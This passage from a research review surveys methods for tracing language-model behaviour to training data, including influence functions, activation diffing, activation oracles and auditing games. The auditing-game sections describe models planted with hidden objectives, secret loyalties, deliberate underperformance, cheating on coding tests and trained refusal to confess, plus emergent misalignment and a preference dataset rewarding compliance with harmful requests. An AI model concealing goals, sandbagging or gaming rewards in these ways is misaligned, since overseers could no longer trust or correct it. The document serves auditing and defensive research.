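Nobody appears to have measured the singular values of this map for a large language model, so we don't know how many directions a given set of tests could determine. Influence functions could provide an estimate, but their damping would change it. Even a good linear estimate might be misleading. Koch and colleagues point out that the instability of a nonlinear inverse problem is not, in general, directly related to the instability of its linear approximation.

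Grouping can also make the observations more stable. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) gives an illustrative case where rewording a prompt lowers the probability of "urgent review" from 0.38 to 0.20 and raises that of "immediate escalation" from 0.17 to 0.35. The total for the two phrases stays at 0.55, so an investigator who compared only totals would not mistake this shift in the model's wording for a change in what it recommends.

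### Predicting a distribution of models

Even the effect of a whole group of training examples has no single value, because starting weights and data order are random, so each training run produces a different model. In distributional training data attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore predict how removing an example would change the distribution of a measurement across training runs. They compare the distributions with and without the example by mean, variance, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

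They estimate these changes without retraining by following the training steps. Suppose training gradually reduces the weight of one example, and let r be the rate at which the model's weights change in response. Averaged over random batches, each step of training updates r to

r + η(g − Hr),

where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on the example and H is the curvature matrix. The term g appears because the example no longer pulls on the weights as hard. The term Hr grows as the rest of the data pulls back. The two balance when Hr = g, so r settles at H⁻¹g, which is the influence function.

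In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, g is −6 for the value 10 once training has reached the minimum, and H is 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between r and −6 by a tenth. Dividing −6 by 4, the number of examples, gives −1.5, the same estimate as before.

In a flat direction, H is zero, so r can keep growing if g has a component there. The theorem assumes that g has no such component, that the step sizes shrink suitably, that the weights approach a local minimum quickly enough, and that the nonzero curvatures are not arbitrarily small. Under these assumptions, r converges to the influence function plus a remainder in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. Unlike the classical derivation, this one does not need a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction. However, the result describes the limit of long training, which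 many language models never reach.

Using this result to predict the distribution of models trained without the example takes little compute. Researchers can train several models on the full dataset, shift each model's weights by r/N, where N is the number of training examples, and treat the shifted models as approximate draws from that distribution.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested these ideas on small networks that predicted the strength of concrete or recognized handwritten digits. In the concrete task, the changes predicted by influence functions and those predicted by following the training steps reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The measurement's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so ignoring that component made little difference.

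They also retrained the concrete network with single examples removed. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds. Some of the poor agreement with retraining in earlier studies may therefore have come from noise between runs rather than bad estimates.

This gives a practical reason to study groups of training examples. If the examples' effects are additive, removing 100 similar examples shifts the average across runs 100 times as far as removing one, so an investigator needs about one ten-thousandth as many runs to detect the shift.

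The choice of comparison also matters for groups. The researchers made 20 versions of each dataset, removing a random 10% of the examples each time, and trained 50 models on each version. They then ranked the removed groups by influence. The table shows how much the top tenth of one ranking overlapped with the top tenth of another.

| Rankings compared | Concrete | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean and Wasserstein distance | 47% | 54% |
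| Change in mean and change in variance | 8% | 11% |

Random rankings would overlap by 10% on average, so knowing which groups changed the mean most did not help find those that changed the variance most. Part of this disagreement may be noise, since 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a variance. Most of the attribution methods also predicted changes in variance poorly. Investigators therefore have better tools for finding what made a behavior common than for finding what made it unpredictable.

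### Rewards known well enough for a task

For rewards, Skalse and colleagues give an exact test of whether a narrower question has an answer. Let f(R) be what an observer sees when the true reward is R, and let g(R) be the result that some task requires. The task tolerates the ambiguity if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

The observer can then use any reward that fits the data, because every member of the equivalence class gives the same result.

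One task with a stable answer is computing an optimal policy for an environment from the observed policy of an entropy-regularized agent in that environment. The reward functions that fit the agent's policy differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, and neither changes which policies are optimal.

An observer who has only error-free comparisons of complete paths can fail at the same task. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 4 and 10, or else 0, 6 and 10. Both sets of rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, so the comparisons can't distinguish them. If the agent must then choose between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst, the coin flip is worth 5 on average. The agent should take it under the first set of rewards but not the second. Using an inferred reward in a changed environment can also fail, as in the example of the new route from A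 to C.

The test also shows when more analysis is pointless. If an agent's long-run values are too ambiguous for a task, so is anything computed from them, including its policy. Combining sources helps when each reveals something the other does not show. For example, long-run values reveal potential shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of complete paths reveal redistribution among reachable steps but miss some potential shaping.

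These results assume unlimited data. With noisy data, the answer must also be nearly the same for all rewards that nearly fit.

The test also works for data sources. Strengths of (1, 1) and (0, 2) give almost the same readings. If a developer doubled both sources, the total would rise to 4 in either case, so the developer can predict the result without knowing which strengths are correct. If the developer removed the second source, the total would fall to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second, so predicting the result requires knowing which strengths are correct.

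### When the stable question is not the one that matters

The main objection to narrowing the question is that the quantity with a stable answer may be one that nobody needs. A developer often wants to remove one data source. If one source is a licensed collection of textbooks and the other is a scraped web forum, knowing that the two together produced a behavior doesn't tell the developer which to drop. Similarly, a distribution over training runs describes models like the released one, but an investigator usually has to explain the released model itself. And an auditor who infers a reward often wants to know what the model would do in a new setting.

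The best reply is that full reconstruction would not answer these questions either. When the data don't determine the split, any method that reports one has taken it from a penalty or a prior. Reporting only the total shows that the split is unknown and where another test would help most. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* makes the same recommendation for placing sensors, and treats weakly informed directions as natural candidates for new observations. In the example, one more test that measured the second source alone, with an error of 0.01, would determine x2 to within about 0.01 and x1 to within about 0.014. For training data, the corresponding test is to retrain without one of the sources.

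A developer can also choose a remedy that works under every remaining explanation. In the example, removing both sources ends the behavior whichever one caused it, though it may also remove useful data.

Averages over runs can give some information about a single model. Suppose a behavior appears in 30 of 100 training runs that include a group of documents, and in 10 of 100 runs that use the same seeds but leave the group out. At most 10 of the 30 models would have shown the behavior anyway, so the group was a counterfactual cause for at least 20 of them. If the released model is one of the 30 and nothing else distinguishes it from the rest, the chance that its behavior depended on the group is at least two thirds. With counts of 30 and 28, the same argument would establish only that the group was a cause for at least two of the 30.

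The reply is weakest when an investigator must decide about a single document and cannot run another test. The observations then do not settle the question, and any definite answer comes from an assumption.

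## The view that the trouble lies in seeing only outputs

The fourth answer is that recovering a model's training causes becomes feasible with access to more than its outputs. Behavior carries limited information about training, and most of the ambiguity described so far arises when an observer sees only behavior.

In principle, more access can't make two causes look alike if they already lead to different observations, so each new kind of observation either splits an equivalence class or leaves it unchanged. But this doesn't show how far the splitting goes, or whether a real investigator will notice the difference.

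### Comparing a model with its base

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the models they started from. They ran both on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

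δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base),

where h is the list of activations at the middle layer. Reactions to particular texts tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it reads.

The shift can be translated into the tokens it most promotes. For a model taught false facts about baking cakes, these tokens included "culinary". Adding a scaled copy of the shift to the model's activations while it writes moves its answers closer to the fine-tuning topic, even when the question is about something else.

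Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model. Error on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried, while error on ordinary text fell in two of them.

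They then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to work out what 33 test models had learned. With five prompts and the readings from the shift, the agent identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. Without the readings, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without them.

The benefit depended on the type of hidden training. Some models had been trained to play a guessing game with a secret word, and chatting with them worked very well because their replies openly discussed the game. For models fine-tuned on harmful advice, the readings alone revealed misaligned data or odd behavior in three of six cases. The readings also revealed the one subliminal-learning model's preference for cats.

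The cat model shows a limit of this method. It had learned from lists of numbers, but the agent described it as fine-tuned for "cat- and pet-centered content". This description received full marks because the scoring was based on which object the model had learned to love. The comparison correctly identified the trait, but an investigator who then looked for training documents about cats would have found none.

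An investigator may not need activations to make such comparisons. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. By default, the method takes 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position, and finds the tokens listed most often. On a family of small models taught false facts about baking, this found more relevant tokens than comparing activations did. The test used a weaker way of translating activations into tokens than the best one available, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having the base model for comparison rather than from seeing inside the fine-tuned one.

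### Asking a second model to read the activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert activations from the model under study into the oracle's prompt and ask, for example, which word the model is hiding. They trained each oracle on about a million examples, which included yes-or-no classification, guessing nearby text and answering questions about a model's instructions. None of these examples came from fine-tuned models.

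| What fine-tuning had taught the model | Oracle's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| To hint at a secret word without saying it | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using internals |
| To obey encoded instructions without revealing them | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using internals |
| Facts about invented people | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 | About 5% for open models without oracle training |
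| To give risky or harmful advice | Average grade of 2 out of 5 | The same grade for Minder and colleagues' method |

In the last row, a grade of 2 means the agent using the oracle identified the topic of the advice. The oracles needed only one question, while the earlier methods in the first two rows used procedures that researchers had tuned for each task.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often give wrong answers, and that they answer even when their confidence is low. The method also rescales each set of activations to a standard size before inserting it. This preserves the direction of a change but not its magnitude, so an oracle can't distinguish a major effect of fine-tuning from a negligible one if both point the same way.

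### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden behavior in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games with human players. In the game run by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), players had to find models that underperformed on purpose, and prompting alone was not enough. According to Kocher and colleagues, the team classified only one of five models correctly.

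The model in the first game had learned 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly, such as recipes with chocolate. On an open copy of this model, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". With multilingual reference texts instead, it found color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

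The researchers could compare these tokens with a list of the claims, but an auditor who saw only "population" would still have to guess that the model believed answers about a country should give its population in parentheses.

AuditBench replaces the human players with an agent, so the same game can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses per attempt and made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

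| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
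| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need control over the raw prompt but not access to the weights. They could also expose features of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made it write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the team had planted the behavior. No tool that used the model's internals helped in this case.

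Tools based on internals helped with some models. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the team had planted a behavior with documents and used the weaker training against confession. In one such model, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But on models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. None of the five tools compared a model with its base, so these results don't test the comparison methods.

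Extra information sometimes made the agent worse because it had to decide what to follow up. Models under honesty steering often claimed to be misaligned in ways they weren't, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other cases, it failed to use good evidence. One tool showed that a model represented the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model cheated on coding tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

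### Whether test models are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results, that fine-tuning on a single topic leaves an unusually strong trace. They mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data of three small models. Adding one ordinary text for every ten on the topic weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. In one model the trace almost vanished at the one-to-ten ratio, but that model had also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

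Later methods did better on diluted data. Diff Mining outperformed the activation comparison at every mixture tested, including the most diluted, which had two ordinary texts for every text on the topic. The secret-word models examined with activation oracles were fine-tuned on data that was 90% chat. But each of these models still had only one planted behavior, while ordinary post-training changes many behaviors at once.

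Mixing in chat data is also a questionable way to make test models realistic. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Comparing activations revealed almost nothing about these biases even without mixing, so narrow training doesn't always leave an obvious trace. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's. In one case, 11.1% of reasoning samples used bullet points, compared with 1.5% before.

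More realistic models are not always harder to interpret. Across 19 test models from an earlier project, a simple tool that turns activations into tokens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The medical models that kept more of their original ability tended to show clearer signs of a racial bias but fainter signs of a gender bias.

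When *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) regenerated the fine-tuning data for one planted behavior with a different procedure, every resulting model was harder to interpret, and the ranking of training methods changed. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how the test model was made, and we don't know which method produces test models that best represent a commercial model.

### Differentiating through one training run

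A developer with complete records can repeat a training run exactly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use this repeatability to calculate what each training example contributed to one particular model. They fix the starting weights and the data order, which removes the variation between runs.

Influence functions for large models approximate the effect of reweighting an example, usually from the finished model. MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through training:

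1. Find how the measured behavior would change with each of the final weights.
2. Load the saved weights and the batch of examples for the last training step, and calculate how much each example affected the behavior through that step.
3. Use the chain rule to find how the behavior depends on the weights before that step. Repeat for every earlier step.
4. Add up each example's effects over all the steps.

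Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training value it sees. If it sees 10 and then 2, it moves to 5 and then to 3.5. MAGIC gives the value 10 an effect of 2.5, which is correct for this run because training on 2 alone ends at 1. If the model sees 2 and then 10, it ends at 5.5, and the effect of the value 10 is 4.5, which is correct for that run.

The method becomes less accurate when many examples are removed, because it adds up their separate effects. In the first run, the value 2 has an effect of −1.5. By adding the two effects, the method predicts that removing both values would leave the model at 2.5, but the model would actually stay at 0.

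Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the results with their method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion weights fine-tuned on instructions, where existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

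This test provides little evidence about overdetermined behavior, such as when either of two documents is enough to teach the model a fact. MAGIC will probably give each document an effect near zero and predict that removing both would also do nothing. The test would rarely reveal this error, because a random 1% portion contains both documents only about once in 10,000 draws.

Investigating each behavior costs three to five times as much as training the model. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model cost about $2.75 million to train, so at that ratio, answering one question about its whole training would cost between $8 million and $14 million.

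Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes its calculated effect only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the effects of the data used in those steps. The method also assumes a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples.

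### Tracing a safety regression in open data

Another way to use full records is to predict what a model will learn from the data, then check whether it did. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this with Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. Most of the team worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

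They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The main version of their method has four steps:

1. Run both answers in each pair through the model before preference tuning and record which features appear.
2. Group pairs whose answers contain similar features, regardless of which answer contains them.
3. In each group, calculate how much more often a feature appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset, which removes general effects such as preferred answers being longer.
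4. Predict that training will strengthen features with a positive result and weaken those with a negative one.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its answers changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes across groups of features. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs. The predictions and the measurements relied on the same features, so this check would miss any change that the features don't capture.

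The method predicted that training on Dolci would make models more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and safety tests after training confirmed this. Ai2 (2026) reports that the researchers traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a model trained on corrected data kept a similar gain in general performance without becoming less safe.

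The search also found behaviors that few people would have thought to test for. One group of pairs rewarded vivid fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and training led models to write it readily.

Other problems were harder to correct. After preference tuning, models gave more links on sensitive topics, most of them invented, and praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire could only partly reduce either behavior.

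This approach avoids much of the difficulty of an inverse problem because it works forward from the training data. The researchers had the data and asked how it would affect the model, so they never had to choose among all the datasets that might have produced the behavior. Ai2 says they needed the individual answers, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. An investigator with only the models from before and after preference tuning could have measured the loss of safety but could not have found the preference pairs responsible.

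### When internal explanations are not unique

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many popular methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of an untrained language model to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive. The activations contained information about the words in the reviews, even though the model had learned nothing about sentiment.

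Seeing inside a model can therefore replace one kind of non-uniqueness with another. The paper describes two causes, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that several explanations fit the data equally well, and it mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that disable or replace parts of a network.

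Suppose components A and B can each produce the same behavior on their own. Disabling everything except A leaves the behavior intact, which suggests that A produces it. The same experiment with B suggests that B does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are equally simple. Disabling each component separately, and then both together, would reveal the redundancy.

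The paper recommends a different remedy for each problem. Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting which explanations they allow, and overdetermination by using more varied interventions. They should also state in advance which questions an explanation e has to answer and how they will measure its errors. The total error is

L(e) = average over questions of D(true answer, answer given by e),

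where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. Dropping questions doesn't help, because an explanation that answers every question correctly will also answer any selection of them correctly.

The paper also recommends running the same analysis on altered networks, such as ones with random weights. Twenty such networks can be enough, since a result stronger than all of theirs has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. For methods that compare a model with its base, a useful control is a model fine-tuned on harmless text. If the method also detects a hidden objective in that model, its other findings deserve less trust.

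### What each level of access settles

Even a unique explanation of how a model works may not reveal its training cause, as in the cat model example. The table lists which ambiguities each kind of access can remove and which remain.

| Access | What it can settle | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | How likely the model is to give a particular answer to a tested prompt | What it does on other prompts, and why |
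| The base model | Which tendencies came from later training | Which data or reward produced them |
| Weights and activations | What the model represents, and what happens when a component is disabled | Which of several mechanisms to credit, and what training produced them |
| Checkpoints | When a behavior appeared | Which examples within that period mattered |
| Full records | Which data and rewards the developers used | Which of them made a difference |
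| Full records and enough computing power to retrain | Whether removing a chosen part of training changes the behavior | How to divide credit among overlapping causes |

Poor access therefore explains much of the difficulty, but not all of it. Even a developer who could run every relevant experiment would need a rule, such as the Shapley value, to divide credit between two documents, either of which alone would have produced the behavior.

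No level of access reveals a model's goal directly. An investigator with the weights can change the model's beliefs, as in the tests on o3, but this distinguishes only between goals the investigator thinks to compare.

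## Do attribution methods find a cause that is already known?

Methods that attribute behavior to training data rest on assumptions that real neural networks usually break. To find out how much this matters in practice, researchers test the methods on behaviors whose cause they already know:

1. Remove one kind of example from the training data, or plant one that was not there.
2. Train models with and without these examples, to confirm that the behavior depends on them.
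3. Score the training examples with an attribution method, and see whether the known cause ranks highest.

If it doesn't, the method may have failed, or the behavior may also have come from examples that nobody thought relevant.

### Removing grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues ran this test on small language models that they pretrained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four points of English grammar and removed the sentences that showed each one. To test the models, they used pairs of sentences and checked whether the model gave the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the largest training budget:

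| Point of grammar | Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy with full data | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

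The test was sometimes less useful with fewer tokens. With 68 million, the full model scored only 58.1% on reflexive pronouns, and removing the relevant sentences raised the score by 3.6 points.

The team kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they scored each of about 5 million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The next table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that showed the grammar point. Gradient similarity does not correct for curvature. Keyword search (BM25) ranks sentences by the words they share with the test sentence.

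| Point of grammar | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | Kronecker-factored curvature | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words like "anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below the best influence method |
| "There" with quantifiers | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below the best influence method |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About equal to the best influence method |

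Reflexive pronouns were easy for keyword search because the team had used those same pronouns to pick out the relevant sentences. The influence methods did best on "there" at every budget. Their precision changed little with the budget, except that it was higher on reflexive pronouns for models trained on less text.

These percentages are rough. The row for "anymore" is based on only 33 pairs, and the filter for question word order caught 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so some sentences counted as misses were probably hits. An investigator would also rarely have a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", questions and facts, but not for the other two points.

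For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the team removed every sentence that named both places, and sentences that named just one if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on 601 facts in the 5.6-billion-token corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts in a Wikipedia corpus. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences in the first corpus and 26% in the second named both places. TrackStar did slightly better here than Kronecker-factored curvature.

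The cause is less certain for these facts than for the grammar. In the first corpus, the filtered model lost 52 facts that the full model had learned, but the totals imply that it also gained about 30. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact can help with another, since a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance is another possible explanation, because they trained each model only once and gave the two models the data in different orders. Some of the 52 facts may not have depended on the removed sentences.

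Most of the influential sentences without the target grammar were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", an influential sentence could be one like "the boy hurt his knee", and for "not playing anymore", it could be one with an ordinary negative. For facts in the Wikipedia corpus, 66% of the top ten sentences under Kronecker-factored curvature named only one of the two places or people in the fact, and 19% named both. The team had removed some of the sentences with one name, so counting them all as misses is too strict.

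Other results look more like errors. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team had rescaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when the sentence is very short.

### Planting facts and habits

When researchers invent a fact, a model can only have learned it from the documents they wrote about it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They then measured what share of the documents about a fact appeared at the top of an attribution method's ranking.

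With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and the success rate of a refined version of Kronecker-factored curvature fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the names of the invented functions appeared only in the documents about them.

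Much of the problem came from how the methods scored each document. They averaged over all its words, although only a few contained the fact. They also used the gradient of the training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right word. This gradient is 1 − p times that of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), so when p is 99%, the training loss gradient is only one hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient.

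Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of simple gradient similarity, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to between 30% and 35%. The model and its training data were the same throughout, so the method caused the original misses.

The log-odds change also helped on a separate set of facts. When the team removed TRAK's highest-ranked documents and retrained, accuracy fell by 8% without the change and by 40% with it. This result is awkward for the theory because the influence formula uses the gradient of the training loss. The altered score no longer estimates what the formula defines, yet it was better at finding documents that mattered. One likely reason is that a finished model already assigns high probability to the words it learned the fact from, so those words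 barely affect its final gradients.

Planted facts can make keyword search look better than it would be in practice. To counter this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) planted 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles designed to weaken clues from shared words. When they disguised the questions, a ranking model trained for the task placed the source article in the top ten 13.2 percentage points more often than the best existing search method. This measures how well a method matches answers to their sources, not the effect of removing the articles.

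In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a model with 1.5 billion weights during reinforcement learning. The model learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten worked examples and then from extra reward on some of its own answers. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded answers made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers changed nothing.

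Attribution methods picked out the rewarded answers more than four times as often as chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps by gradient size without using any information about the habit. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, but within those steps they did no better than chance. This was partly due to the experiment's design, since every answer in a step shared one gradient. When Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each answer, the results changed from one random seed to the next.

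One signal held up on all three seeds. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in the right direction when Nautiyal compared it with the gradient of the same tokens in the model's actual responses. As with the invented facts, averaging over a whole text seems to have hidden the evidence.

### Sentences that only resemble the grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether influential sentences that lack the target grammar really matter. They trained five models with 67 million weights on Wikipedia text and studied 15 points of grammar:

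1. They ranked the training sentences by their influence on one set of test pairs.
2. They used hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contained the grammar itself.
3. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data.
4. They retrained each model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, and tested it on different pairs.

For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every point of grammar in every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search had less effect.

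The sentences also mainly affected their own grammar point. Removing the sentences for one point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for other points. Many of the sentences shared part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose the right pronoun in sentences with a relative clause, although it has no relative clause.

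For five points of grammar, Dai and colleagues were also able to remove 60,000 sentences that contained the grammar, and this had less effect than removing the influential sentences. Many other direct examples stayed in the data and could have taught the same grammar, so the result doesn't mean that direct examples are unimportant.

The experiment's rules may have let some direct examples through, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The drops also tended to be larger for grammar the models had barely learned. In those cases, the removal may have changed the models' preferences about the stock phrases in the test rather than about the grammar. That doesn't explain every result, because the models scored 82% on sentences with "only", and removing the influential sentences lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random ones did.

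This makes Sindlinger and colleagues' results look better. Their test counted a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" as a miss, but such a sentence may well have helped teach a model about "himself".

### Choosing bad advice by its influence

Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because the training examples can have little in common with the misbehavior they cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a broad set of questions. The researchers scored each example's influence on those answers, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained 12 times for each choice of which fifth to remove. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

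| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The differences were larger when the team trained on a small selection alone. Training on one selection of 5% of the examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. When the team split the data into ten equal groups by influence, the most influential group produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random group did, and the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points lower. The scores therefore contained information about the effects of training.

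They did not identify a small set of examples responsible for the misalignment. A random 5% of the examples made the model about as misaligned as the full dataset did, so the behavior was heavily overdetermined, and removing any fifth of them left more than enough to produce it.

An example's influence also depended on the model. Scores from other models were usually less useful for filtering Olmo's data than Olmo's own scores. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores, while different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A reader therefore can't tell from an example's text alone how much it will influence a given model.

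Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these traits worked less well than choosing them by influence score. Part of the difference came from how well the model learned the original task. When they trained it on the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% normally.

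### Attributing to a concept

An influence score depends on how one measures the behavior. The usual measure is the loss on a particular answer, so the score can reflect incidental details of that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a misaligned answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

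Their alternative measures how strongly the model represents a concept, such as "evil", while it processes the answer. If a(x) is the list of activations at one layer and v is the direction that represents the concept, the measurement is

f(x) = v · a(x).

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, the modified formula linked the behavior to training examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

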